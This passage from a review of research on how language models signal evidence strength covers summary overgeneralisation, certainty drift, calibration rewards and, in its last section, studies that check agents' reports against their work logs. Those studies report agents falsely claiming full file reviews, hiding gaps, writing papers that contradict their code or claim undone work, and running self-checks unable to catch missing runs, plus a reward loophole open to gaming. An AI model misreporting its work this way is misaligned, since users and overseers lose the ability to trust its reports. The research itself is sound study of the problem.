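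He also reports that the models represent grade and truth separately. He built a set of claims in which the two were unrelated and found that the direction that predicted grade predicted truth no better than chance. But the classifiers separated "high" from "low" almost perfectly on this set, probably because most of the "low" claims came from one source with a standard sentence pattern. If so, the classifiers were detecting the source, which would explain equally well why the direction did not predict truth.

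The study gives reason to distrust the grades these models state, but little reason to think they assess the evidence soundly and fail to report it. Tayebi Arasteh notes that better prompts or a little training might improve the stated grades. He did not test closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which are much more capable than even the largest models in the study.

### Summaries that drop the limits of a study

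A model can also misstate the evidence by leaving out the words that limit a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, 2025) looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some models also summarised 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee called a conclusion broad if it made an unquantified statement about a whole category of people or things, described a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

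One abstract, for instance, reported that the drug dulaglutide, given weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 summarised this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. That claim also covers other doses and longer periods, which the trial did not test. It is therefore partly an extrapolation, but the summary's wording does not indicate this.

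The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. Only 20% of the abstracts did. In the last column, the request included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
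| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | Not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |

Asking for accuracy made every model tested less accurate, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made inaccuracies more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it, but they did not test this explanation. Newer models often did worse than older ones, though ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception.

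Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new articles for other doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. However, the experts set a high standard, since they have less reason to exaggerate than university press offices do. The models were also not told who would read their summaries.

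Some of the broad conclusions differ only slightly from the source. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as a broader conclusion, though many readers would not notice it, and they did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader statement. Their percentages are therefore not rates of false claims. But the past tense can be the only sign that a sentence reports a particular test, as it is in patents.

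Models may favour broad statements because they rate them as more credible than people do. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that models rated scientific conclusions and unquantified generalisations more highly than both laypeople and experts did.

### Certainty raised and lowered in rewriting

No one appears to have published a direct replication of Peters and Chin-Yee's study using current models. The closest follow-up is *From 'May' to 'Is'* (June 2026), by Belem, Wu and colleagues. They had models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and used GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. In a check with 129 people, participants agreed only weakly with one another, but GPT-5.4 mini's judgements were closer to their average than a typical participant's were.

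When five models paraphrased scientific findings, they changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the sentences. When they rewrote the findings as newspaper reports, they changed it in 44% to 75%, compared with 24% in news versions written by people. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In radiology, the changes also accumulated with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

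Instructions helped only partly. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, the share of news sentences that changed in certainty fell from 64% to 42%. The remaining changes were about as likely to lower certainty as to raise it. Setting the models' "temperature" to 0, which reduces randomness, made changes more common. Peters and Chin-Yee had found that the same setting made broad conclusions less common, so it is not a reliable fix.

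Among the larger models in the study, Claude Opus 4.7 raised certainty in news reports more often than it lowered it (32% of sentences against 24%), while GPT-5.4 lowered it more often than it raised it (31% against 15%). Later GPT models can be more cautious still. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) reported on 12 models that revised 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would "hold up under peer review". The models saw only the paragraph. In paragraphs that analysed results, GPT-6 Astra added 1.3 qualifications per 100 words that had no basis in the original, compared with 0.08 for Claude Opus 5.5. It also retracted 8% of the original claims.

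One paper used readability scores to show that summaries from the journal *eLife* simplified their source articles more than other summaries did. GPT-6 Astra left out this result and treated the question as open, writing that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

However, many of the changes were improvements. Two doctoral students checked 58 claims against the full papers and agreed that GPT-6 Astra had changed 48 of them. Both considered 28 of these changes justified and 10 unnecessary. The qualifications added by three models were justified less often. Of 60 qualifications, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 justified and 3 wrong.

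Whether the models added qualifications depended heavily on the request. They added almost none when Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, but even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added some when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The evidence was the same each time, so readers cannot tell from the presence or absence of a caveat whether a claim has been tested. AI reviewers may reinforce this habit. Two models scored the revised paragraphs lower after another model had removed the unsupported qualifications.

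### Belief, knowledge and the wording of a claim

A writer can also signal the basis for a claim with words such as "believe", "know" or "according to". *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that tests whether models understand the differences between such words. The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, appeared in November 2025 and covers 24 models and 13,000 questions.

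Suppose a user writes, "I believe that copper melts at 500 °C," then asks a model whether they believe this. The right answer is yes, although copper melts at about 1,085 °C. On questions about a user's beliefs, GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true, but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Yet the most recent models in the study were more than 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*.

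A model asked about a belief may check the fact instead, which probably explains some of these errors. KaBLE also has limited bearing on whether models state how strong the evidence is, because a belief may rest on a careful test or on a guess. Still, the same error could mislead readers of a technical summary. If the source says that the inventors believe an alloy is stronger, and the model writes only that it is or is not stronger, the reader can't tell that the claim was an opinion.

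In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (July 2026), Du, Wastl and colleagues examined how the wording of a statement affects whether a model accepts it. They worded each of 3,462 false claims, such as "London is the capital of France", in 19 ways. They gave these to 18 open-weight models with 1 to 30 billion weights, then dropped two models that knew too few of the facts. They counted a claim as accepted if, after reading it, the model answered "yes" to the false version and "no" to the true one.

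The models were more likely than average to accept a claim that cited an authority, such as the World Factbook, and less likely to accept one that began "My brother believes" or used "might", as a careful reader would be. But commands ("Remember that…"), emotional appeals and language meant for small children also made them more likely to accept false claims, although none of these add evidence. Formal language had the same effect, which is a concern for patents and other technical writing.

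These results may not carry over to untested claims. Du and colleagues used only statements that contradicted facts the models had already learned, whereas nobody knows whether an untested claim is true. None of the 19 wordings was designed to contrast a measurement with a prediction, and the models were fairly small.

### Labels for a model's own proposals

No published study appears to have asked a model to label its own proposals as tested or untested and then checked the labels against the literature. The research on grades, summaries and beliefs starts from claims supplied by someone other than the model, as do most of the claim-checking benchmarks.

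The closest source on this question is a technical specification, *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026). It describes a record that links each claim in an AI system's output to evidence for or against it, and separates the confidence a model declares from the confidence the evidence supports. One version of the rules labels any claim with an evidence score below 0.05 "speculative", regardless of how confidently the model writes.

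According to the specification, its labels do not establish whether a source supports a claim or whether the claim is correct. They may also not establish whether anyone has tested the claim, because a system that missed the relevant paper could give a low evidence score to a claim that a laboratory had already tested.

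## Training models to give calibrated confidence

In Tayebi Arasteh's study, the evidence grades that models gave were no better than guesses, but he had not trained the models to give them. Since 2022, researchers have trained models to rate how likely their answers are to be true, mostly by changing the rewards used in training.

### Why right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.3 points by guessing and none by abstaining, and guessing is the better strategy whenever that chance is above zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that this helps explain why models still invent facts. Developers choose data and training methods partly by test scores,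 so they tend to keep those that make a model guess.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little. They also point to results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong, but it was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

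School exams sometimes discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%. For the model with a 30% chance, a guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so the model should abstain. With a penalty of 3, it should abstain unless it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it.

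In one test, each of four models answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The table shows the models' SimpleQA scores without this safeguard and then with it. The questions did not mention a penalty.

| Model | Accuracy | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
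| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Stating the penalty in the question also helped, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 even without the safeguard. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models without the safeguard overestimated how often they were right and scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

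Abstaining also throws away information. An engineer may well want an answer that has a 30% chance of being right, as long as the model states that probability.

### Rewarding an honest probability

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get the best average score by stating the real chance. A developer can turn it into a reward by subtracting the squared error from 1. Suppose again that an answer has a 30% chance of being right. A model that reports 30% confidence gets 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 if the answer is right and 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.79. A model that reports 90% confidence gets 0.99 if the answer is right and 0.19 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.43.

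Used alone, this reward has a loophole. A model can give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0%, and earn the full point every time. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, warn that methods that reward only calibration can push larger models towards this. They therefore add a point for a correct answer:

reward = o − (p − o)²

Here p is the stated confidence, and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the real chance of being right is q, the expected reward is q² − (p − q)². The second term is zero when p equals q, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the real chance. Because q² grows with q, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% now gets a reward of 0, while an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated honestly,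 gets 0.09 on average.

This works because the squared error cannot exceed 1. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalty has no upper limit. If it replaced the squared error, the honest 30% answer would earn about −0.31 on average, and the deliberately wrong answer would again be the better choice.

Researchers obtained probabilities from language models before they used such rewards, and Damani and colleagues describe two studies from 2022 that did so. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues prompted models to answer "true" or "false" and took the probability of that word as the model's confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in an answer, using the model's actual accuracy as the target.

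Damani and colleagues used their reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer from incomplete evidence. To measure *expected calibration error*, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They also tested the model on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

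| Reward in training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On datasets other than HotpotQA, rewarding only correct answers left the model worse calibrated than before training. Adding the calibration term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On the other datasets, confidence and accuracy still differed by 21 percentage points on average. The model also gave high confidence to several answers to the same question when only one could be right.

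Prompting reduced calibration error much less than training did. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only on correct answers to reason about its uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration term had an error of 0.09 even without such reasoning.

*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) describes training a similar model on general-knowledge questions with the Brier reward alone. Calibration error on those questions fell from 42.0% to 15.7%, but on school mathematics, an unfamiliar subject, it rose slightly, from 32.2% to 33.3%. The model did become better at ranking its right mathematics answers above its wrong ones. A different method, which used training targets based on entropy (a measure of how spread out a set of possibilities is), lowered the error to 7.2% on general knowledge and 3.2% on mathematics, though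 mathematics was the only unfamiliar subject in the comparison.

Other scoring rules work besides the Brier score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares models trained with five scoring rules on 965 forecasting questions. All five had a lower Brier score and a lower calibration error than the untrained model. The model trained on the Brier score had the lowest Brier score, while the one trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error. The loophole does not arise in this kind of forecasting, because a model can't choose which event to forecast.

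### Confidence in each claim of a long answer

A literature summary may contain dozens of claims, some well tested and others little more than guesses. A single probability for the whole summary would not show which are which. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to state its confidence throughout a paragraph, in phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance" or "I am certain".

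Band and colleagues trained Llama in two steps. First, they had it write many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model summarised them. If 90% of the paragraphs gave the same answer to a question, the summary gave that answer with 90% confidence. They trained Llama on these summaries to write the same way. In the second step, another model read a paragraph by Llama and assigned probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The higher the probability it gave the right answer, the more reward Llama received.

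The resulting model was much better calibrated than a version of Llama trained only to be factual, and at least as accurate. This held for human readers on trivia questions, and for simulated readers on science exam and biomedical questions. Both kinds of reader were told to ignore what they already knew.

Band and colleagues also had the model write short biographies of 500 people, a task it had not trained on, and checked each claim separately. The calibrated model again did better than the factual one, although part of its higher accuracy came from making vaguer claims. Its biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne gives 75% confidence that he was chief designer for teams "like Ferrari and McLaren" and says he may have been born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne was born in South Africa, so the uncertainty was justified, but the biography did not mention the correct answer.

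More recent work tries to train the confidence of each claim directly. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) explains why adding a Brier reward to the usual training gives only a weak signal about each claim's confidence. The training algorithm generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with the highest reward. But the answers contain different claims, so one may score higher because its claims were easier, even if its confidence was no better calibrated. The paper's method starts from a single answer, corrects the confidence values that do not match whether the claims are true, and trains the model to prefer the corrected version. Since both versions make the same claims, the model can learn only from the difference in confidence. A user can then hide all claims below a chosen confidence.

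Researchers can also estimate confidence in a claim without training the model. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compares several ways to do this. The best was generally to have the model answer the same question several more times and check whether those answers supported the claim. Removing claims that the other answers rarely supported made long answers much more accurate. This method works less well when a question has several correct answers, because the model may give different answers without being wrong.

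Agreement between a model's answers does not show that anyone has tested a claim. If many articles predict that a new alloy will be strong, a model that has read them may repeat the prediction every time, and the claim would get high confidence even if nobody had made the alloy. The first step of Band and colleagues' training has the same weakness, because it also bases confidence on how often the model repeats a claim.

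### Forecasting biological experiments from related results

Most calibration training uses trivia or mathematics, where the answer is already settled. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, applied it to experimental evidence. Their dataset, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 hypotheses for training and 6,000 for testing, divided equally among three areas of biology:

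- whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a certain line of cancer cells
- whether a line of cancer cells needs a certain gene in order to grow
- whether a genetic variant goes with a certain human trait, in a stated direction.

Each hypothesis has a hidden result from a direct test. The model sees up to 16 results from other experiments and must state the probability that the hidden result supports the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is about a drug's effect on a gene, the evidence might include the same drug's effect on that gene in other cells, the effect of a drug that works in a similar way, and unrelated measurements. Biologists ranked the types of evidence by relevance. About a third of the hypotheses come with plenty of informative evidence, a third with some, and a third with little or none.

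Igoe and colleagues tested two leading models from July 2026 and an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B. They also trained three versions of Qwen3, which they call Ibis0. Two state a probability in text, one after reasoning and one immediately, and were rewarded with 1 minus the squared error. The third is a classifier, which outputs a number instead of text. Half of the hypotheses are supported. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

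| Forecaster | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | 0.193 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 |

GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their Brier scores were worse than that of the constant forecast, by more than chance can explain. Their probabilities were generally too low. One likely reason is that positive results are much rarer in the original data than in EDB-Bio. Only about 9% of the measurements in the drug experiments show a significant effect, and the cell needs the gene in only about 10% of gene and cell pairs. A biologist who knew this would start from a low probability, which is reasonable in a laboratory but worsens the score on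 a test where half of the hypotheses are supported. The genetic associations come from a catalogue of mostly positive findings, and on these Claude Opus 5 beat the constant forecast, with a Brier score of 0.202.

Telling the models to start from 50% made them somewhat better calibrated but worse at ranking. Adjusting their probabilities afterwards, using hypotheses with known results, brought their calibration close to Ibis0's.

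Splitting the Brier score into parts shows how much such an adjustment could help. On a balanced test, the score is roughly 0.25, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for separating supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. Claude Opus 5 had a penalty of 0.079 and a credit of 0.050. With perfect calibration it would have scored about 0.20, close to the two versions of Ibis0 that write text but still worse than the classifier. Such an adjustment moves the probabilities without changing their order, much as the strict prompt in SoundnessBench made models reject more proposals, both good and bad. Because AUROC depends only on that order, the classifier's lead in AUROC had to come from learning something about the biology.

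### What carries over to a new field

The classifier's training on biology did not carry over to new areas. Igoe and colleagues trained it on two areas at a time and tested it on the third. The table gives the Brier scores on the left-out area.

| Area left out | Qwen3, untrained | Trained on the other two areas | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| Genes needed for growth | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
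| Genetic associations | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |

The classifier kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration, but essentially none of the improvement in separating supported from unsupported hypotheses. In two of the three areas, it did no better than always forecasting 50%. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that even the calibration result may be partly an effect of the test design. All three areas have the same balance of supported and unsupported hypotheses. A classifier that learned to keep its forecasts around 50% would look better calibrated in any of them, but this would not help in a field where 5% of hypotheses are supported.

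Igoe and colleagues also revealed the evidence one result at a time, to see how much each result changed a model's forecast. All the models tended to change their forecasts too much. Untrained Qwen3, answering without reasoning, changed its forecasts about eight times as much as the outcomes justified. Ibis0 without reasoning came closest to the right amount. The classifier had the best overall score, but it still changed its forecasts more than twice as much as it should have.

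A good overall score can hide this because a model may do well without using the evidence much. On genetic associations, the classifier gave the correct outcome an average probability of 73% before it saw any evidence, and seeing all 16 results raised this by only five percentage points. More than half of those hypotheses had hidden results that appeared as evidence elsewhere in the training data. But removing such cases from all three areas changed the Ibis0 models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so memorised results explain little of their success. Igoe and colleagues attribute the high initial probability to variants that people tend to inherit together, which are often associated with the same traits.

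Better probabilities could help researchers decide which experiment to run next. Igoe and colleagues used the classifier to estimate how much each of 16 possible experiments would reduce its uncertainty, and chose the most informative one. The first experiment chosen this way provided 0.155 bits of information on average, where one bit would settle a question with even odds. The best choice by a model simply asked to pick an experiment provided 0.062 bits. But they also used the classifier to measure the information gained, so the test favoured experiments that would change the classifier's own forecast. Measured by how quickly belief in the correct outcome grew, the method was only slightly better than asking Claude Opus 5.

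### Training on scientific papers

Developers can also prepare a model for technical work by training it further on scientific papers. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, tested 18 models, including seven that developers had trained on scientific text and the general models those seven were built from. Each model wrote paragraphs about 2,500 scientific concepts, then listed references for them.

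The models trained on science did slightly worse overall than the general models on two automatic checks of factual claims. They also sounded slightly more certain. Software that rates how certain the wording is, on a scale from 1 to 6, gave their paragraphs a median of 4.87, compared with 4.84 for the general models. But they gave slightly less probability to the words they wrote, about 86% per token compared with 88%. Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the assertive style of scientific papers without the matching knowledge.

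The results for individual models support this conclusion only weakly. Five of the seven scientific models sounded more certain than the models they came from, and four assigned less probability to their own words. Only three did both, and all three were small models. The difference in wording was tiny, and the software can't measure whether a model's stated certainty is justified. The developers used different data and training methods, so the study can't show which part of the training caused the changes.

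The result for references was clearer. All seven scientific models scored lower on valid references than the models they were built from, on a measure that also takes the number of references into account. At least half of their answers had no reference that the check could match to a real publication. Training on more papers evidently did not teach these models which paper a fact came from.

The source-aware methods described earlier show that models can learn this if the training is designed for it. But even when a model cites a source correctly, readers can't tell from the citation alone whether a figure was measured or predicted.

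### Probability of truth and evidence of a test

None of the rewards in these studies depends on whether a model correctly says that a claim has been tested. In the earlier example of 100 claims, with a reward of 1 minus the squared error, the model that says "80%" every time would earn an average of 0.84 on both tested and untested claims. It would earn the same if it falsely added that a laboratory had tested every claim.

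Band and colleagues' reward does depend on the wording, because it is based on the forecast a reader makes from the whole paragraph. But the model could get a higher reward for falsely writing that "researchers have measured this" about a true claim, because that could make the reader more confident in the claim.

HotpotQA training came somewhat closer to teaching models about evidence, because the model had to judge its chances when paragraphs were missing. But the reward still depended only on whether the answer was right, so a lucky guess with no evidence counted the same as an answer based on both paragraphs.

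Training on EDB-Bio cannot teach a model to tell tested claims from speculation either. Every hypothesis in it has been tested, but the result is always hidden from the model, so the model has to extrapolate for every forecast. The label "not supported" also covers two outcomes. In about two thirds of the unsupported drug hypotheses, the experiment found no clear effect, and in the rest it found an effect in the opposite direction. In the other two areas, inconclusive results make up about 85% of the unsupported hypotheses. A low probability therefore means that the experiment is unlikely to confirm the hypothesis, not that the hypothesis is false.

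A proper scoring rule works for any yes-or-no question, including whether anyone has tested a claim. To train a model on that question, a developer would need examples of claims known to be tested or untested. Databases such as the Gene Ontology record information of this kind, but the models in the studies above were trained on whether claims were true.

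## Comparing agents' reports with records of their work

Many of the claims AI agents make can be checked against a log of their work. An agent is a language model that works through a task by running commands, opening files and reading the results, and the software around it usually logs each step. If an agent writes "I ran the tests and they all passed", anyone with the log can see whether it ran them, without searching the literature or judging whether the claim is plausible. An agent *overclaims* when it reports work that its log shows it did not do.

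### Claims to have read every file

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared reports with logs for 12 models. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, appeared in September and consists of five file-review tasks: turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a cloud configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. Every model could have taken in all the files for a task at once. The request did not push the agent to hide anything, and it asked the agent to state how it had scoped its review.

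Under a lenient rule, a file counted as read if the agent had seen at least one line that appears in no other file. The agent could see that line by opening the file, running a search or having a subagent (a second agent that takes on part of the work) do either. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each agent's final message and saved report with the list of read and unread files. It judged whether the agent had admitted leaving files unread, kept silent about it or falsely claimed to have read everything.

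Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unread. The last three columns of the table divide these incomplete reviews into groups.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Kept silent | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 17% | 19% | 64% |
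| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 82 of 100 | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 33% | 8% | 58% |
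| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67 of 100 | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 57 of 100 | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| All | 774 of 1,140 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Of the reports on incomplete reviews, 80.4% misled the reader, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the gap. Grok 4.6 seldom made a false claim but usually left the gap unmentioned, while Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or denied it. Counting only false statements would make Grok seem far more honest than Opus, although Grok admitted its gaps less often.

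The rule is lenient about partial reading but strict about searches. If an agent searched every file for a password and some files had no match, those files counted as unread, though the agent had in a sense covered them. Some reports that didn't mention unread files may therefore be less misleading than they seem. This caveat doesn't apply to the false claims, because the judge counted only explicit statements that the agent had read files in full.

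Each task also contained one to four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but they had warned their readers. Skipping files clearly explains some of the difference, because agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the evidence for them and under 2% otherwise. It may not explain all of it, because the miss rates pool all five tasks, and a task with a lot of text may lead agents both to skip files and to overlook defects in the files they open.

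In another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Agents covered every file more often when they used subagents. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The Claude models failed to disclose incomplete reviews more often with subagents than without them. An agent that delegates may know only what its subagents reported, and Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's warning, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, that the model can pass on such reports without verifying them.

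The likely cause is training that rewards work for looking finished. OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims by its model o3, whose graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then began rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The three GPT-5.6 models came after that change and still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, so the new training did not solve the problem. It may have helped, but OverclaimBench did not include o3 for comparison.

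These rates don't apply to agents' everyday work. Smyth and colleagues chose large, nested collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus.

### Research papers checked against code and logs

A research paper contains many more claims about work done than a file review does. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Ten scientists, most with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed the research directions from their own unpublished plans and set the conditions a good follow-up must meet. The agents received these conditions in advance, along with the original paper, its code and its data. They had to submit their own code and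 logs with the finished paper.

GPT-6 Astra judged each of the 135 submissions four times for integrity, completeness and scientific standard. None passed on all three, and only 21 passed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of those, GPT-5.6-Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. All 90 papers by the other six agents failed it. Of the 114 papers that failed, many for more than one reason, 90 did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done.

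A single failed criterion was enough to fail a paper. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 2,376 verdicts on individual criteria, about 18 per paper, and found that the agents had met the criterion in 80% of them. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 18 criteria, only about 40% of its papers would pass. But this strict rule does not fully explain the failures, because six of the agents wrote no paper that met even 90% of the criteria.

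Some of the failures were small. One agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 epochs (passes through the data), when the logs recorded 320. Another reported ten repetitions of an experiment after running nine. Papers failed criteria on whether they matched the code 52% of the time, but failed a criterion against presenting hand-typed results as computed 1% of the time. Most of the failed papers therefore described something close to what the agent had done, but a reader who tried to repeat the work would be following an inaccurate description.

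Agents can also mislead themselves. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included only one setting. It then wrote a second program to confirm that every experiment had finished, but took the list of experiments from the launch program instead of the original plan. The second program therefore reported 41 of 41 runs complete, though four planned experiments had never started. The log would show that the agent had checked its work, but the check could not have found the missing runs. Lee and colleagues found lenient checking in 58 of the 64 submissions whose logs they read by hand.

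GPT-6 Astra was both the judge in this benchmark and the model behind its most successful agent. To see whether this mattered, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions. Claude passed 12 on integrity, GPT-6 Astra had passed six, and the two agreed on 22. Both judges found the fewest faults in OpenAI's agents and the most in the open-weight ones, so favouritism probably does not explain the broad order. The total of 21 passes is less certain, because another judge might have passed considerably more, and nobody has established which of the two judges grades more like a human expert.

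### Where unsupported numbers come from

When a number in an agent's paper has no support, the agent may have made it up or copied it from the wrong result. To find out which is more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Forty-five were settings, not results. Of the other 211, 158 were traceable to the result the paper described, 47 were in the agent's files but only for a different experiment, metric or run, and six were not in the files. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, metric or run.

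Some of these errors are mix-ups. One agent reported an existing method's accuracy as that of its own new method. Another reported the result of a single run as the average of three. In such cases the number is a real measurement, but the agent did not test the claim.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents typically misattribute numbers rather than invent them. Their evidence is weaker than the four-in-five figure suggests, because the files hold so many numbers that most values turn up somewhere by chance. When the researchers slightly altered reported numbers to make them certainly wrong, 88% still matched something in the files, so an invented number would usually have been counted as misattributed. For example, one agent reported that a method needed 1.57 times as many operations, and the only match was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. The clear mix-ups show that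 misattribution happens, but the study can't show how many of the 47 numbers the agents invented. The six numbers missing from the files weren't necessarily invented either, since an agent may compute a value without saving it.

### A checker that traces numbers to their source

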